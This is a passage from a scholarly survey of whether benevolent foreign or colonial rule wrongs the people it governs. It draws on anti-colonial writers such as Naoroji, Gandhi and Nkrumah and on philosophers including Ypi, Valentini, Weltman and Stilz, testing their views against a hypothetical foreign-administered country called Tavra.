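None of this shows that Iraqis would have accepted a better occupation. Toby Dodge's *Iraq* (2006) compares the British and American attempts to build an Iraqi state, and treats imposing order as only one stage. The state must also develop an administration that does not depend on force, and its people must develop a shared civic identity. Paying tribal leaders can help with order while making the later stages harder, because the leaders then have their own fighters and source of money.

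### An experiment with native and alien rulers

In all these cases the rulers' foreignness is mixed with other things, such as armies and memories of conquest. In *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (2016), Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, including Hechter, tried to separate foreignness from a ruler's other characteristics through a laboratory experiment with American and Israeli college students. They measured how far participants complied with native and alien rulers, and tested whether a ruler's ability to punish made up for being alien.

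Participants complied less with alien rulers, even without a history of conquest, and the ability to punish did not close the gap. This counts against a strong version of Hechter's thesis, on which people care only about how well they are governed.

A weaker version of Hechter's claim survives, in which foreign rulers start at a disadvantage but can overcome it with a good record. A laboratory session is too short to test that, because participants can't experience twenty years of honest courts. Compliance is also an imperfect measure of legitimacy. People obey rulers they despise to avoid punishment, so obedience is weaker evidence of what they believe when a ruler can punish them.

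### Which cases, and whose acceptance

In his review of the book, Alexander Cooley praises its "rabble-rousing selection of cases", which ranges from colonies to company mergers, universities in receivership and stepfamilies. The selection is also one of the book's main weaknesses. Stepchildren, like people under alien rule, cannot remove the person in charge, but it is hard to see what a child's eventual affection for a stepfather would tell us about Korea. Cases chosen partly because foreigners succeeded can show that success is possible, but not how often to expect it. Hechter himself says that alien rulers govern well in a minority of cases.

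Factions create another problem because they can disagree about whether to accept the same rulers. Many Iraqi Kurds welcomed the Americans who had removed Saddam Hussein, while many Sunni Arabs saw his removal as the loss of their country. In Genoa, the clans could agree on an outsider because each feared the other clans more. Tavra has just had a civil war, so its people might accept the foreigners for the same reason. But a foreign ruler who is accepted only because the factions distrust each other has a reason to maintain that distrust.

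### Two famines

Hechter returned to the failures of alien rule in his 2021 comparison of the Irish famine of 1845–50 with the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33. Potato blight set off the Irish famine, while Soviet policy caused the Ukrainian one. The British government believed in free markets and the Soviet government in state planning, so Hechter argues that ideology cannot be the whole explanation. Both places were ruled from a distant capital by people of another culture, who let food leave the country while its farmers starved.

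His explanation is that both governments suffered little for their indifference. The Irish and Ukrainians had too little influence over the central government to force a change of policy, and both places kept producing food for their rulers. He thinks native leaders might have done more, because they usually have more incentive to respond to their own people.

That "might" is important because famines also happen under native rulers, and Hechter lists those in Maoist China, Cambodia and North Korea. He overstates the contrast between the two governments when he says that the Soviet Union, unlike Britain, provided some food relief. British soup kitchens fed about three million people a day in the summer of 1847, before the government closed them. The closure supports his argument better than a complete absence of relief would, since it shows that the government could feed the Irish and chose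 to stop.

Ukraine also raises a problem for Hechter's theory of incentives. He argues that the threat of secession gives a ruler reason to govern better, and suggests that fear of a French invasion through Ireland might have produced kinder policies there if it had lasted into the 1840s. But Stalin did fear losing Ukraine, and Hechter allows that this may have made Soviet policy harsher. A ruler who fears secession can make concessions or crush the people who might secede. Hechter needs to explain when to expect each response, which may depend on whether the territory is strong enough to make repression difficult.

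### Acceptance without a right to rule

Even if Hechter is right and most Tavrans come to accept their foreign administration, their acceptance would not give it a right to rule. People can accept a government because they have never heard a case against it, or because they expect any alternative to be worse. They can also accept a native dictator, and few would infer that the dictator is entitled to govern. Some philosophers do give a people's attitudes moral weight. Stilz, for example, makes affirmation of shared institutions part of her account of legitimacy. But giving attitudes that weight requires a moral argument, which Hechter doesn't offer.

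Hechter's cases still matter because opponents of foreign rule sometimes rely on the claim that people always experience it as a wrong. He notes that many people in Hong Kong would prefer British rule to rule by Beijing. If they are sincere and well informed, a critic of colonialism can still argue that British rule wronged Hong Kong, but can't base that argument on their resentment of it.

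## Anti-colonial writers: good rule is no substitute for self-rule

The best-known sentence against good foreign rule comes from the British politician Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman. In November 1905, less than two weeks before he became prime minister, he said that "good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves". A year later Dadabhai Naoroji made it the theme of his presidential address to the Indian National Congress, the main organisation of Indian nationalists. The Spectator's *Self-Government for India* (1906) replied that the sentence was true of the English and most Europeans but false of Asians, who it said had never governed themselves or wanted to. But Japan had had an elected house of parliament since 1890, and the day after the article appeared the shah of Persia signed a constitution that provided for one.

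Campbell-Bannerman's sentence does not explain why good government is no substitute for self-government. Anti-colonial writers gave reasons that were quite different from one another, and not all of them would apply to Tavra.

### Naoroji on the drain and the broken pledges

Naoroji, a scholar and businessman from Bombay who sat in the House of Commons from 1892 to 1895, spent much of his career arguing that Britain ruled India badly by British standards. In 1871 he drew up a balance sheet of British rule, reprinted in Fordham University's *The Benefits of British Rule, 1871*. He credited Britain with bringing peace, schools and a free press, and with abolishing suttee, the burning of widows. He faulted it for repeatedly breaking its pledge to give Indians a fair share in the higher administration of their own country. Britain also taxed Indians while giving them hardly any say, though it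 treated representation as a birthright of British subjects.

The largest item was what Naoroji called the drain, the wealth that went from India to Britain with no adequate return. He estimated that it totaled more than £500 million by then and over £12 million a year. He said Indians called the system a "knife of sugar" because it was smooth and sweet but still a knife.

The drain came partly from employing British officials. Indian taxes paid their salaries and pensions, and they spent or saved much of the money in Britain. Patel, in *Dadabhai Naoroji believed the Indian civil service was the reason for India's poverty*, explains that Naoroji directly linked the size of the drain to the number of Britons governing the country. Live History India's *Naoroji's 'Drain of Wealth' Approach* gives his estimate as up to a quarter of India's yearly tax revenue. Naoroji complained to a friend that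 the English took Indians' bread and then asked why they were not eating it. Later, Naoroji (1901), in *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India*, blamed the drain for India's famines.

At first, none of this was an argument for independence. In 1871 Naoroji wrote that only the British could regenerate India, and he expected Britain to do justice once it understood what Indians wanted. By 1906 he was asking for self-government.

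If the foreign state in Tavra pays its own officials and takes nothing home, there is no drain of wealth. Naoroji also complained of a drain of "wisdom", because experienced administrators retired to Britain and left nobody to guide the next generation. Tavra would suffer this loss even under generous rulers, though the rulers could stop it by training Tavrans for the senior posts. The complaint about broken principles depends on the ruler's principles. A foreign state that gave its own citizens no vote would be consistent in denying one to the Tavrans, but the Tavrans would have just as little say in their government.

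Campbell-Bannerman had said that good government was no substitute for self-government. According to a press cable in the National Library of New Zealand's *India*, Naoroji asked in 1906 how much less an economically evil and unconstitutional government could be a substitute. His inference is sound, but it depends on Campbell-Bannerman's premise. Naoroji still had not explained what would be wrong with foreign rule that drained no wealth and kept every promise.

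### Gandhi on English rule without the Englishman

Mohandas Gandhi wrote *Hind Swaraj* in ten days in November 1909, on a ship from England to South Africa, and published his own translation as *Indian Home Rule* (Gandhi, 1910). The book is a dialogue between an Editor, who gives Gandhi's views, and a Reader, an impatient nationalist. The Reader wants the English to leave because they take India's money, keep the best posts for themselves and behave insolently. The Editor asks whether their presence would still be harmful if they stopped doing these things.

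The Reader refuses to answer, comparing the question to asking whether there is any harm in keeping company with a tiger that has changed its nature. Many scholars of colonialism react similarly today. *So What's Wrong with Colonialism?* reports that they treat its title question as rhetorical at best and insidious at worst.

The Editor's objection to gentle English rule also applies to the Reader's proposal that India have a flag, an army and a parliament like England's. The Editor calls this proposal "English rule without the Englishman" and says it would turn India into "Englishtan". *Swaraj*, or self-rule, begins when people learn to rule themselves, which for Gandhi means mastering their desires and living under institutions that help them do so. They have to achieve this themselves, since "what others get for me is not Home Rule but foreign rule".

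This makes Gandhi surprisingly tolerant of the English themselves, and in 1909 foreign legal authority was not his main complaint. He says the English may stay if they act as servants of the people and respect Indian ways. In his view, villages that modern civilisation has not reached already have home rule, whatever authority Britain claims over them. He thinks some Indian princes are worse tyrants than the English and would resist them just as much. He even says he would bow his head to the English if they could secure the welfare of the whole people.

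He later demanded full independence and came to think that comfort made subjection worse. In 1930 he wrote that golden shackles are worse than iron ones because people easily forget they are wearing them (collected in *The Gospel Of Freedom*). On this view, the Tavrans' growing contentment with their clinics and courts would be a reason for concern.

*Hind Swaraj* implies that independence may change only the officials if a country copies its former ruler's system. A British judge sent Gandhi to prison for sedition in 1922, for example, and independent India kept the sedition law in its penal code until 2024. The constitution of 1950 also borrowed heavily from British models. One member of the assembly that drafted it complained that they had wanted the music of the veena or the sitar and had got an English band.

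Gandhi makes two objections to copying English institutions, without clearly separating them. One is that the institutions are bad in themselves. He calls Parliament a costly toy and says hospitals spread sin, because people who expect a cure take less care of their bodies. Few people today would accept his view of hospitals. But if he is right, these institutions are as bad for the English as for Indians. UCLA's *Hind Swaraj* denies that the book is an attack on the West as such. That is a little too generous, since Gandhi does want to drive out "Western civilisation", but he takes much of his case from English and American critics of modern life.

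The more plausible objection is that people do not rule themselves if they inherit or copy institutions without deciding whether they want them. This applies more to the sedition law than to the constitution, which the assembly debated for nearly three years. It does not apply to all copying. Japan, the Reader's model, had chosen its new institutions from several European countries and could change them again, which seems consistent with self-government.

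### The right to make one's own mistakes

Other writers admitted that self-government might go badly and claimed it anyway. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while the country was still under American sovereignty, put this most bluntly. He preferred a government "run like hell by Filipinos" to one "run like heaven by Americans". People usually leave out his reason, quoted in quezon.ph's *That most famous phrase* (2025), that "no matter how bad, a Filipino government might be improved". *Remembering Quezon* (2007), by his grandson writing as mlq3, gives sources that date the remark to about 1922. Quezon repeated it in 1939 and explained that Leonard Wood, an American governor-general, had provoked him by trying to undo his predecessor's transfer of power to Filipinos. He added, to laughter, that he was not admitting that Filipinos would govern like hell or that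 Americans could govern like heaven.

Quezon's reason is instrumental, and it holds only if people can correct a bad government of their own. Ferdinand Marcos imposed martial law on the Philippines in 1972, and Filipinos did not remove him until 1986.

Gandhi made a stronger claim in March 1931, when he wrote that freedom is not worth having unless it includes "freedom to err and even to sin". That October he added that every nation is fit to manage its own affairs, "no matter how badly". On this view, being free to go wrong is part of what freedom means, whether or not anyone learns from it. People also quote Gandhi on a nation's "right to make mistakes", but that line dates from December 1947, four months after independence, when he was pressing India's own government to end its controls on food and cloth.

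Another famous version comes from Kwame Nkrumah, who led the Gold Coast to independence as Ghana in 1957: "We prefer self-government with danger, to servitude in tranquility." His newspaper had used it as a motto since 1948. It is nearly a translation of a Latin saying that Rousseau attributed to a Polish nobleman in *The Social Contract* and that Thomas Jefferson quoted in a 1787 letter. In the passage as Kenworthy (1959) reprints it in *Nkrumah of Ghana speaks*, Nkrumah goes on to say that "the mistakes we may make will be our mistakes" and that Ghanaians will have to put them right. He says that a people under foreign rule blames its rulers for its mistakes, and that its sense of responsibility stays dull.

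Mill would have agreed with much of this, but he left it to the rulers to decide when a people was ready. Nkrumah (1953) replied in *Today we are here to claim this right to our independence*, a speech to the Gold Coast assembly, that the only test of readiness is a people's willingness to take on the responsibility, and that only the people can say when it is willing. Resolution 1514 took a similar position seven years later. Nkrumah's test avoids the problem of a ruler who judges in his own favour, but it doesn't show that the new government will be good. Nkrumah could not treat the results of self-government as irrelevant, because he said in the same speech that it is "not an end in itself" but a means to a good life for everyone.

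### Getachew on independence in an unequal world

Nkrumah did not think a new state could achieve this alone. In a speech that Columbia University reprints, he called Ghana's independence "meaningless" unless it was linked to the liberation of all Africa. The political theorist Adom Getachew builds on such statements in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), a study of African and Caribbean leaders and Black American thinkers. Getachew argues that these leaders saw empire as a world order that included some peoples only as unequal members and so exposed them to domination, meaning others' power to interfere with them at will. This idea of empire is wider than the usual one, in which empire is one people's rule over another and ends when the rulers leave.

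Ethiopia was an independent state when it joined the League of Nations in 1923, but the League made it accept special obligations concerning slavery and the arms trade. When Italy invaded in 1935, it cited slavery in Ethiopia to argue that the country was unfit for membership. Ethiopia had no foreign governor before the invasion, but its inferior standing in the League helped Italy justify imposing foreign rule.

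If empire is a world order, ending it takes more than making each colony independent. Getachew describes how anti-colonial leaders won a right to self-determination at the United Nations and tried to form federations in Africa and the Caribbean, so that small states would depend less on their former rulers. In the 1970s they campaigned for a New International Economic Order, a programme to give poor countries control of their natural resources, better prices for their exports and more power over multinational companies. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1974, but rich countries never put most of it into practice. *The Continued (if Limited) Emancipatory Potential of Self-Determination* notes that Getachew sees this failure as the fall of the whole vision.

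Her account shows a limit of the benevolent-ruler test, which involves only one ruler and one people. Even if the administration left Tavra tomorrow, Tavra might still sell its only export to a single foreign buyer and borrow from a single foreign bank. The Tavrans could then elect a government, but it would have little power to change anything. Nkrumah analysed this condition in a book on neocolonialism.

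Not every inequality between countries is domination. Almost every small country has to accept world prices, and often nobody in particular sets them. The remedy, a federation or an international body strong enough to protect people who have just won the right to govern themselves, can also overrule them. Jamaicans voted in 1961 to leave the West Indies Federation, partly because they did not want it to control their taxes and industry, and the federation collapsed the next year.

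Getachew's essay *The State's Imperial Shadows* (2021) applies this history to Stilz's book *Territorial Sovereignty*. Stilz bases rights to territory partly on people's need to stay where they have built their lives, which protects the grandchildren of settlers as well as the people the settlers displaced. Getachew considers the claims that Indigenous communities pass down through generations and those that colonial and neocolonial subjects have outside their own territory. A Jamaican in 1960, for example, was a British subject who could move freely to Britain. In 1962 Britain restricted that right, and a few weeks later Jamaica became independent. A theory that only gives each people its own territory would leave out anything Britain may have owed Jamaicans for three centuries of rule.

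### When independent governments rule badly

The main objection to all these writers is that many independent governments treated their own people badly. In Kenworthy's pamphlet of 1959, Nkrumah promises a state that protects free speech and is "jealous of the rights of minorities". The year before, Ghana had passed a law that let the government hold people for up to five years without trial. J. B. Danquah, who had helped found the party that brought Nkrumah home in 1947, died in detention in 1965. By then Nkrumah had made Ghana a one-party state, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

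The people who make a mistake may not be the ones who suffer from it, and talk of "our mistakes" hides this. Wellman (2021) makes a related point against Stilz in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* He accepts that people have a claim against interference when they merely behave less well than they should, but denies that they have one when they violate the rights of others. By this standard, Ghana had a right to build an unprofitable dam, but no right to imprison Danquah without trial. Gandhi's freedom "to sin" is too broad if it allows a nation to sin against its own members.

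Defenders of self-rule can accept this and still oppose foreign rule. If Ghana's government had no right to imprison Danquah, it should have released him, and other states could have pressed it to do so, but Britain would not have gained a right to come back. It is harder to say whether Britain should have stayed longer if it could have foreseen what would happen. Delay did not obviously help elsewhere. Portugal kept Angola and Mozambique until 1975, and both had long civil wars afterwards, though Portugal had done little to prepare them for independence.

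Gandhi would reply that rule by a native tyrant is not self-rule, which is consistent with what he says about the princes. But if only good native government counts as self-rule, the argument no longer explains why people should prefer bad government by their own leaders to good government by foreigners.

Getachew's account suggests another reply, that new states inherited colonial institutions and a poor place in the world economy. Nkrumah warned African leaders in 1963 that if colonial conditions continued, the resentment that had overthrown colonialism would turn against them (*Read Kwame Nkrumah's inspiring speech at the founding of the OAU*). This inheritance explains some of the new states' failures but does not excuse them all. Botswana was also a poor former British territory, and it has held regular multiparty elections since independence in 1966.

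Minorities are a more serious problem for the anti-colonial argument, because they can use it themselves. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the castes that other Hindus treated as untouchable, feared that Indian self-rule would mean rule by the higher castes. He asked for a separate say within India, much as Indians were asking for one within the empire. In 1932 Britain agreed to let his people elect some representatives separately. Gandhi, who said a free India would have no room for untouchability, began a fast to the death because he thought separate electorates would split the Hindus. Ambedkar gave way in return for more reserved seats, which all voters would fill.

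New governments usually answered that secession would leave states too weak to resist foreign control. Katanga was a good example, a mining province that broke away from the Congo in 1960 with the help of Belgian troops and a Belgian mining company. The argument was harder to use against Biafra, which broke away from Nigeria in 1967 after massacres of Igbo people. President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania recognised Biafra in 1968, arguing that people cannot owe allegiance to a state that does not keep them safe. Only three other African governments did the same.

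## Unequal terms: whether colonial rule has a wrong of its own

Anti-colonial leaders mostly argued against actual empires, but since 2013 philosophers have debated how much of the case against colonialism survives the benevolent-ruler test. In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues that even a kind coloniser does wrong by creating and upholding a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. Under equal and reciprocal terms, everyone has a say in the shared rules, and the rules give each side's claims the same weight. Ypi doesn't ask whether a kind coloniser is better than a cruel local ruler.

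### Why Ypi sets nationality and land aside

A nationalist would say that each cultural group has a claim to govern itself, and that colonisers violate that claim. Ypi does not try to refute this, but she wants an objection to colonialism that people who reject nationalism can also accept.

Another familiar answer is that colonisers take territory that belongs to someone else. Ypi worries that the usual theories of territorial rights have often helped colonisers. If people acquire land by working it, hunters who move from place to place acquire much less than farmers do. In the eighteenth century the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel used this reasoning to defend the colonies in North America. He wrote that the Indigenous peoples there "rather ranged through than inhabited" the land.

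Some theorists hold instead that a state has a right to its territory because it delivers justice there. But then a people whose state does not deliver justice seems to have no claim against a more just invader. These theorists usually add that the invader must not overthrow a legitimate government. Ypi replies that, on their theory, a government that fails to deliver justice is not legitimate. A right to stay where one lives does not solve the problem either, because colonisers can take over the government and let everyone stay, as in Tavra, where nobody has lost a home or a field.

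These arguments show that a theory of territory may fail to rule out colonialism, but they do not show that taking land is a minor wrong. In *Justice and Colonialism*, Moore (2016) points out that Indigenous people in settler societies repeatedly name the loss of their land as one of the main wrongs done to them.

### Equal terms at the start and afterwards

Ypi builds on Immanuel Kant, who thought that people may visit foreign countries and offer to trade or associate with the inhabitants. Kant complained, however, that European trading companies treated the inhabitants "as nothing". Ypi thinks that two peoples who meet for the first time have a duty to avoid hostility, negotiate as equals and set up institutions in which both have a say. Those institutions then settle who may use which land. Until they exist, she treats claims to land like a friend's preference for red clothes, which matters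 when you buy the friend a present even if there is nothing special about red.

An association falls short of this ideal if one side imposes it or if its institutions give one side less of a say. Ypi argues that colonial rule always has the first fault and usually has the second. The administration in Tavra has both. If it gave every Tavran the same vote as its own citizens, the only remaining fault would be that it was imposed.

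Ypi holds that people who are offered an association must consent to it, and a signature may not be enough. In 1840 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with a representative of Queen Victoria. In the English text, they gave up "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Māori text, they gave up the government of their land but kept the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship", which Ypi considers very close to sovereignty. She does not think cultural differences made fair agreements impossible. William Penn's negotiators in Pennsylvania, for example, made the effort to learn the customs of the Lenape and Susquehannock.

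To explain why good results don't remove the wrong, Ypi imagines parents who have forced their child to marry a drunken bully. They regret it, end the marriage and force the child to marry someone kinder and richer, but the child again has no say. So Ypi could accept that most Tavrans are better off and still say that the foreigners wrong them. She also concedes that fairer institutions might make up for the wrong of imposing them, so her account does not settle whether the foreigners should leave.

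Ypi's account also implies that independence is neither necessary nor sufficient to end colonial injustice. She thinks France no longer does an injustice to the residents of Guadeloupe and Martinique, who are French citizens and elect members of the French parliament. In 2013 she thought France had not restored justice in those African states that were formally independent but still depended on it for almost everything.

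### Does Sweden wrong Canadians or Canada?

Laura Valentini (2015), in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, replies that Ypi does not make clear who is owed equal terms. Suppose Sweden takes over Canada peacefully but without asking, and then governs it justly, with equal political rights for everyone. Sweden seems to have wronged somebody, and Valentini asks whether the victim is each individual Canadian or Canada as a collective.

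If the victims are individual Canadians, the rule might wrong them because nobody may rule people without their consent. But the police may stop an attacker who never consented to their authority. Limiting the principle to lasting rule doesn't help, because a government may also keep ruling someone who would consent only to laws that let him injure whomever he likes. Hardly anyone in Spain or the Netherlands has consented to their government. On this principle, those governments would now be doing the same wrong to their own citizens that their predecessors did in the Americas and South Africa.

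Ypi anticipates this objection. She compares citizens to children in a family, who did not choose it but will eventually help to run it. She says citizens of an ordinary state are equally subject to the laws and equally able to change them. Valentini answers that no democracy makes people equally able to change the law, since an American president has far more power to do so than a voter. If Ypi means only that citizens have equal legal rights to take part, Canadians would also have those rights under Swedish rule, and would outnumber the Swedes by about four to one.

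Ypi also suggests that laws should track the will of the people who live under them, but democracies routinely outvote minorities. Perhaps it is enough for people to endorse their membership of the state, whatever they think of particular laws. Valentini objects that a few anarchists who reject the Swedish state would then make it guilty of the same wrong as a coloniser. Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, adds that annexations few people call colonial, such as Russia's of Crimea, also force membership on people.

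If the victim is Canada itself, Canada must have a will that others ought to respect. Valentini accepts that states can have a will, since they sign treaties and declare wars. But she is a normative individualist, which means she thinks groups matter morally only because they serve the legitimate interests of individuals. A tyranny has a will too, and might oppose a takeover that its subjects would welcome. If the takeover wrongs the tyranny, the state must matter apart from the people in it, which normative individualists deny.

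Ypi could say that only reasonably just collectives have a will that outsiders must respect. Sweden would then wrong Canada by taking it over, but a just state could take over a very unjust one without committing this kind of wrong. Ypi rejects that result because people who had no say in their old government should not have a new one forced on them. Valentini points out that this is again a claim about what individuals are owed, so the problems of the police and the anarchists apply again.

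### No wrong of its own

Valentini concludes that colonialism has no distinctive procedural wrong, meaning a wrong in how people make decisions rather than in what they decide. In her view, colonialism was wrong because of the murder, racism, exploitation, forced removals and unequal status that came with it, all of which also happen outside colonialism.

She offers two ways to reach this conclusion and does not choose between them. If collectives matter only because they secure justice among their members, Sweden does nothing wrong by taking over Canada and governing it equally justly. On this view, people feel otherwise because real takeovers are usually violent and predatory, and a rule against all takeovers is still the best policy.

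Collectives may also serve other interests. People may have an interest in seeing their institutions as their own creation, as Stilz thinks, or in having outsiders respect their accepted ways of making decisions. Valentini compares ignoring those ways to jumping a queue in Britain. Either interest would explain why Sweden wrongs Canada. But Valentini thinks these interests count only if the institutions are reasonably just, and that those of many colonised societies, and of their colonisers, probably were not.

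Valentini does not say how just a society must be to have a claim against a peaceful takeover, and much depends on the answer. Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. If that made it too unjust, Sweden could have taken it over in 1970 without doing this kind of wrong, and hardly any state in 1900 would have had such a claim. If Switzerland was just enough, some of the societies that Europeans colonised may have been too.

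Moore objects that a view like Valentini's cannot explain the deep intuition that colonial rule always wrongs its subjects. She says people often treat this, like the wrongness of slavery, as a fixed point from which to build a theory. Valentini can attribute the intuition to real takeovers, but people's feelings about an imaginary kind slave owner also come from real slavery, and few would conclude that the kind owner does no wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the kind owner has an obvious victim.

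On Valentini's view, the Tavrans can still complain of unequal political status, though they could make the same complaint about a Tavran dictator. In a reply to Agrawal and Buchanan in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, Weltman (2026) points out that a wrong can be present in every case of colonialism without being unique to it. Ypi places colonialism in a family of wrongs that includes apartheid. She could give up the claim that its wrong is unique and still hold that colonial rule is always wrong, if she could explain who the victim is when Sweden takes over Canada.

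### The people taken together

Han van Wietmarschen (2018) thinks Valentini poses a false choice. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* argues that the coloniser has an unequal relation to the plurality of people it rules, meaning all of them together. Ten people can be too heavy for a lift even if none of them is too heavy alone, and they do not need a collective mind for that to be true. Similarly, a foreign state can rule the Tavrans unequally without wronging some further being called Tavra.

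This account fits Tavra well. The foreigners make laws for the Tavrans, who make none for the foreigners. That is true even if some Tavrans are happy with the arrangement, and whatever their last government wanted. Canada is a harder case, because everyone there has an equal vote once Sweden has taken over. The inequality would have to lie in how the union began, when Swedes made the decision for everyone.

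Van Wietmarschen grants that this view raises new questions. An obvious one is which people to count together. A town that voted heavily against the national government is also a plurality of people living under laws that others chose, but it isn't a colony. To explain the difference, one has to say what makes the Tavrans or the Canadians a people. Ypi assumes that we know what makes a group a political collective, but her argument needs more than that assumption if it is to avoid relying on nationality and territory.

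### Settlers who negotiate politely

The philosopher Cara Nine objects that Ypi's theory leaves room for some settler colonialism. Weltman describes Nine's example in *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine*. Val and Adrien have agreed to turn a plot of land into a cinema. Then a newcomer arrives whom they must treat as an equal. If their plan is only a preference, the newcomer can reopen the matter and perhaps stop the cinema. On a larger scale, settlers could arrive in a country, negotiate fairly and end up changing how the inhabitants use their land.

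Ypi requires the inhabitants to consent, but she thinks they may be morally wrong to refuse a fair offer. Nine's solution is to give independent moral weight to the obligations people already have to one another, such as those between Val and Adrien. That weight does not depend on who owns the land. Moore's work suggests why these obligations matter most when many people arrive. A few settlers may not disturb anyone's way of life, but it does not follow that the same is true of a hundred thousand.

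Weltman replies that Nine's solution would also protect what earlier settlers built. Guatemala's institutions grew out of Spanish colonisation. If their moral value now makes it wrong for Germany to colonise Guatemala, the Spanish settlement seems to have become legitimate. Nine could say that time or reparations have put the old injustice right, but she has argued elsewhere that a people's claim to sovereignty does not fade with time. She could instead limit the protection to just associations, but then colonising an unjust one may not be wrong in principle.

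Nine could give a better reply. If Val and Adrien's grandparents stole the plot, Val and Adrien may owe something to the family who lost it, but they owe nothing extra to a newcomer unconnected with the theft. Likewise, Guatemala can owe a great deal to its Indigenous peoples without owing Germany anything.

### Accepting the benevolent coloniser

Weltman would rather accept the gap in Ypi's theory than close it. He imagines Afghans who flee a famine and set up a farming commune in Colorado, which has plenty of land. This seems acceptable, but they are not governing anyone. In a harder version of the case, in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism* (Weltman 2024), the Afghans claim part of Colorado and set up a just, democratic government there. Hunger may justify growing food on someone else's land, but it is hard to see why it would justify making laws for the people who already live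 there. Ypi likewise allows people in desperate need to use land provisionally, but not to found institutions on that basis.

Weltman is a cosmopolitan, someone who thinks moral duties do not stop at borders. Some cosmopolitans accept that colonial rule is not wrong in itself. Charles Beitz took this position in 1979, arguing that colonies have a right to independence insofar as independence would reduce injustice. Nobody in this debate defends the real empires. Weltman considers colonial projects among the worst things people have done to each other, because of their effects.

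This position makes it easier for cosmopolitans to be consistent. Weltman argues that Ypi really relies on a right to self-determination, since the second marriage is wrong because the parents force it, however good it turns out to be. But if a people has a right strong enough to keep out even a just coloniser, it could also use that right to keep out migrants or refuse to share its wealth with poorer countries. A rich region could use it to secede and stop paying taxes. Quebec could use it to leave Canada, although First Nations tend to fear that they would fare worse in an independent Quebec. Cosmopolitans who object to these uses have to explain why the right should still block every coloniser.

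A people's right to make its own laws need not include a right to turn away every migrant, just as a woman's right not to be forced into marriage does not let her close the street outside her house or stop paying taxes. A migrant who settles in Tavra would live under Tavran law. The two rights do overlap, because enough migrants could change who makes that law, but most immigration is nowhere near that scale.

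Cosmopolitans who take Weltman's view must accept that a sufficiently good coloniser does no wrong, and therefore that the Tavrans have no right to independence if foreigners would govern them at least as justly as Tavrans would. Weltman accepts the same conclusion about annexation, and imagines Canada bloodlessly annexing the United States and bringing it universal health care. He can still oppose every colonial project anyone is likely to propose, because real colonisers do not govern this well.

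Weltman also points out that colonised people often objected to the effects of colonialism. In 1930 the Indian National Congress demanded complete independence in a declaration that mostly lists the harms of British rule, from economic ruin to bad education. But the Congress began by claiming freedom as an inalienable right of the Indian people, and it listed the loss of that freedom separately from the economic damage. It is hard to believe that better British rule would have satisfied the Congress.

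## Authorship: a people's interest in making its own institutions

If better British rule would not have satisfied the Congress, Indians must have wanted something from their institutions besides good results. On Stilz's account, people are both "takers" of institutions, who benefit from safe streets and honest courts, and "makers", who want to decide with others how to run their common life. The Tavrans do well as takers but have almost no role as makers.

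In Stilz's case of France annexing Libya, the Libyans gain as takers and also get a vote. That should satisfy anyone whose reason for valuing democracy is that denying people a vote marks them as inferior. If the Libyans still have a complaint, makers must care which group they decide things with, as well as whether they have a vote in it.

Stilz concludes that the problem lay in the continuing association with France, however it began. She thinks that saying France should undo a conquest proves too much, because nearly every state grew by conquest. France took Normandy and Languedoc in the thirteenth century, and nobody thinks it has to give them back. The age of the conquest does not explain the difference either. Britain conquered Ireland and India long before the United States took the Southwest from Mexico in 1848, yet most people think independence was required for Ireland and India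 but not for the Southwest.

### What it takes to affirm a state

A state depends on ordinary people paying taxes, obeying the law, respecting one another's property and cooperating with the police. Stilz follows the philosopher Christopher Kutz in treating this as a joint activity, in which each person intends to do their part in something they do together. But people may also do these things out of fear. She draws on Hegel's idea that free citizens must have their rights protected and must also experience the state as their own doing.

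For Stilz, citizens "reasonably affirm" their state when two conditions hold. The first, minimal justice, requires the state to protect basic rights, including personal security, subsistence and the ability to form and express political opinions. The second, subjective legitimacy, requires that most citizens actually affirm their cooperation while they have those protections. A group that meets both conditions has an interest in self-determination if it also has a political relationship of its own, through a state, a province or a broadly representative party or liberation movement. A people, in her account, is therefore a political community, so Belgium and India can each be one people despite containing several nations.

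Stilz argues that affirmation matters practically because rulers who lack it have to use more force. Her more controversial reason for valuing it is that people who affirm their state can see it as their common creation. Albert Einstein reportedly said that he regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, like dealing with a life insurance company, so being ruled by an equally just coloniser would have made no difference to him. Stilz compares this attitude to a tourist's. If Argentina annexed Brazil tomorrow, a tourist there would only need to learn some new laws, but a Brazilian who cared about what Brazilians had built together would have lost something. She admits that if most people were like Einstein, the objection to a reformed empire would be much weaker.

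When a people cannot affirm its state, it may have a claim to a new one. Stilz thinks the claim is strong if four things are true:

- the state, though decent now, coerced or oppressed the group in the past;
- the group has been unable to affirm it for a long time;
- the group has representative practices that it can affirm more willingly;
- the group could build minimally just institutions on them.

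Stilz compares a people with a history of oppression to the wife of a former alcoholic. The wife can reasonably want to leave even if he is now sober, loving and sorry. Stilz thinks Scots and Quebecers have a weaker claim because they have no comparable history. They might have to bear more of the burden of separating, or settle for more autonomy.

### Hawaii's vote for statehood

Stilz uses Hawaii to show that later affirmation can make up for a conquest. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. According to the US National Archives, 21,269 people, more than half of the Native Hawaiian population, signed a petition against annexation in 1897. Stilz thinks there was a case for restoring the monarchy at that time, but that it lapsed as discrimination declined and people came to support the union. As evidence, she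 cites a referendum, which she dates to 1954, in which she says 93 percent of the population supported statehood.

The vote took place on 27 June 1959. Statehood Hawaii, a website critical of how Hawaii became a state, gives the result as 132,773 to 7,971, so just over 94 percent of those who answered the question said yes. According to the site, this was only 35 percent of eligible voters, but its total seems to include foreigners and military personnel who could not register. The State of Hawaii's *Elections* puts the number of people who could register in 1960 at 231,914, which would make the yes votes about 57 percent of them. Time reported in 1959 that 85 percent of the electorate had voted.

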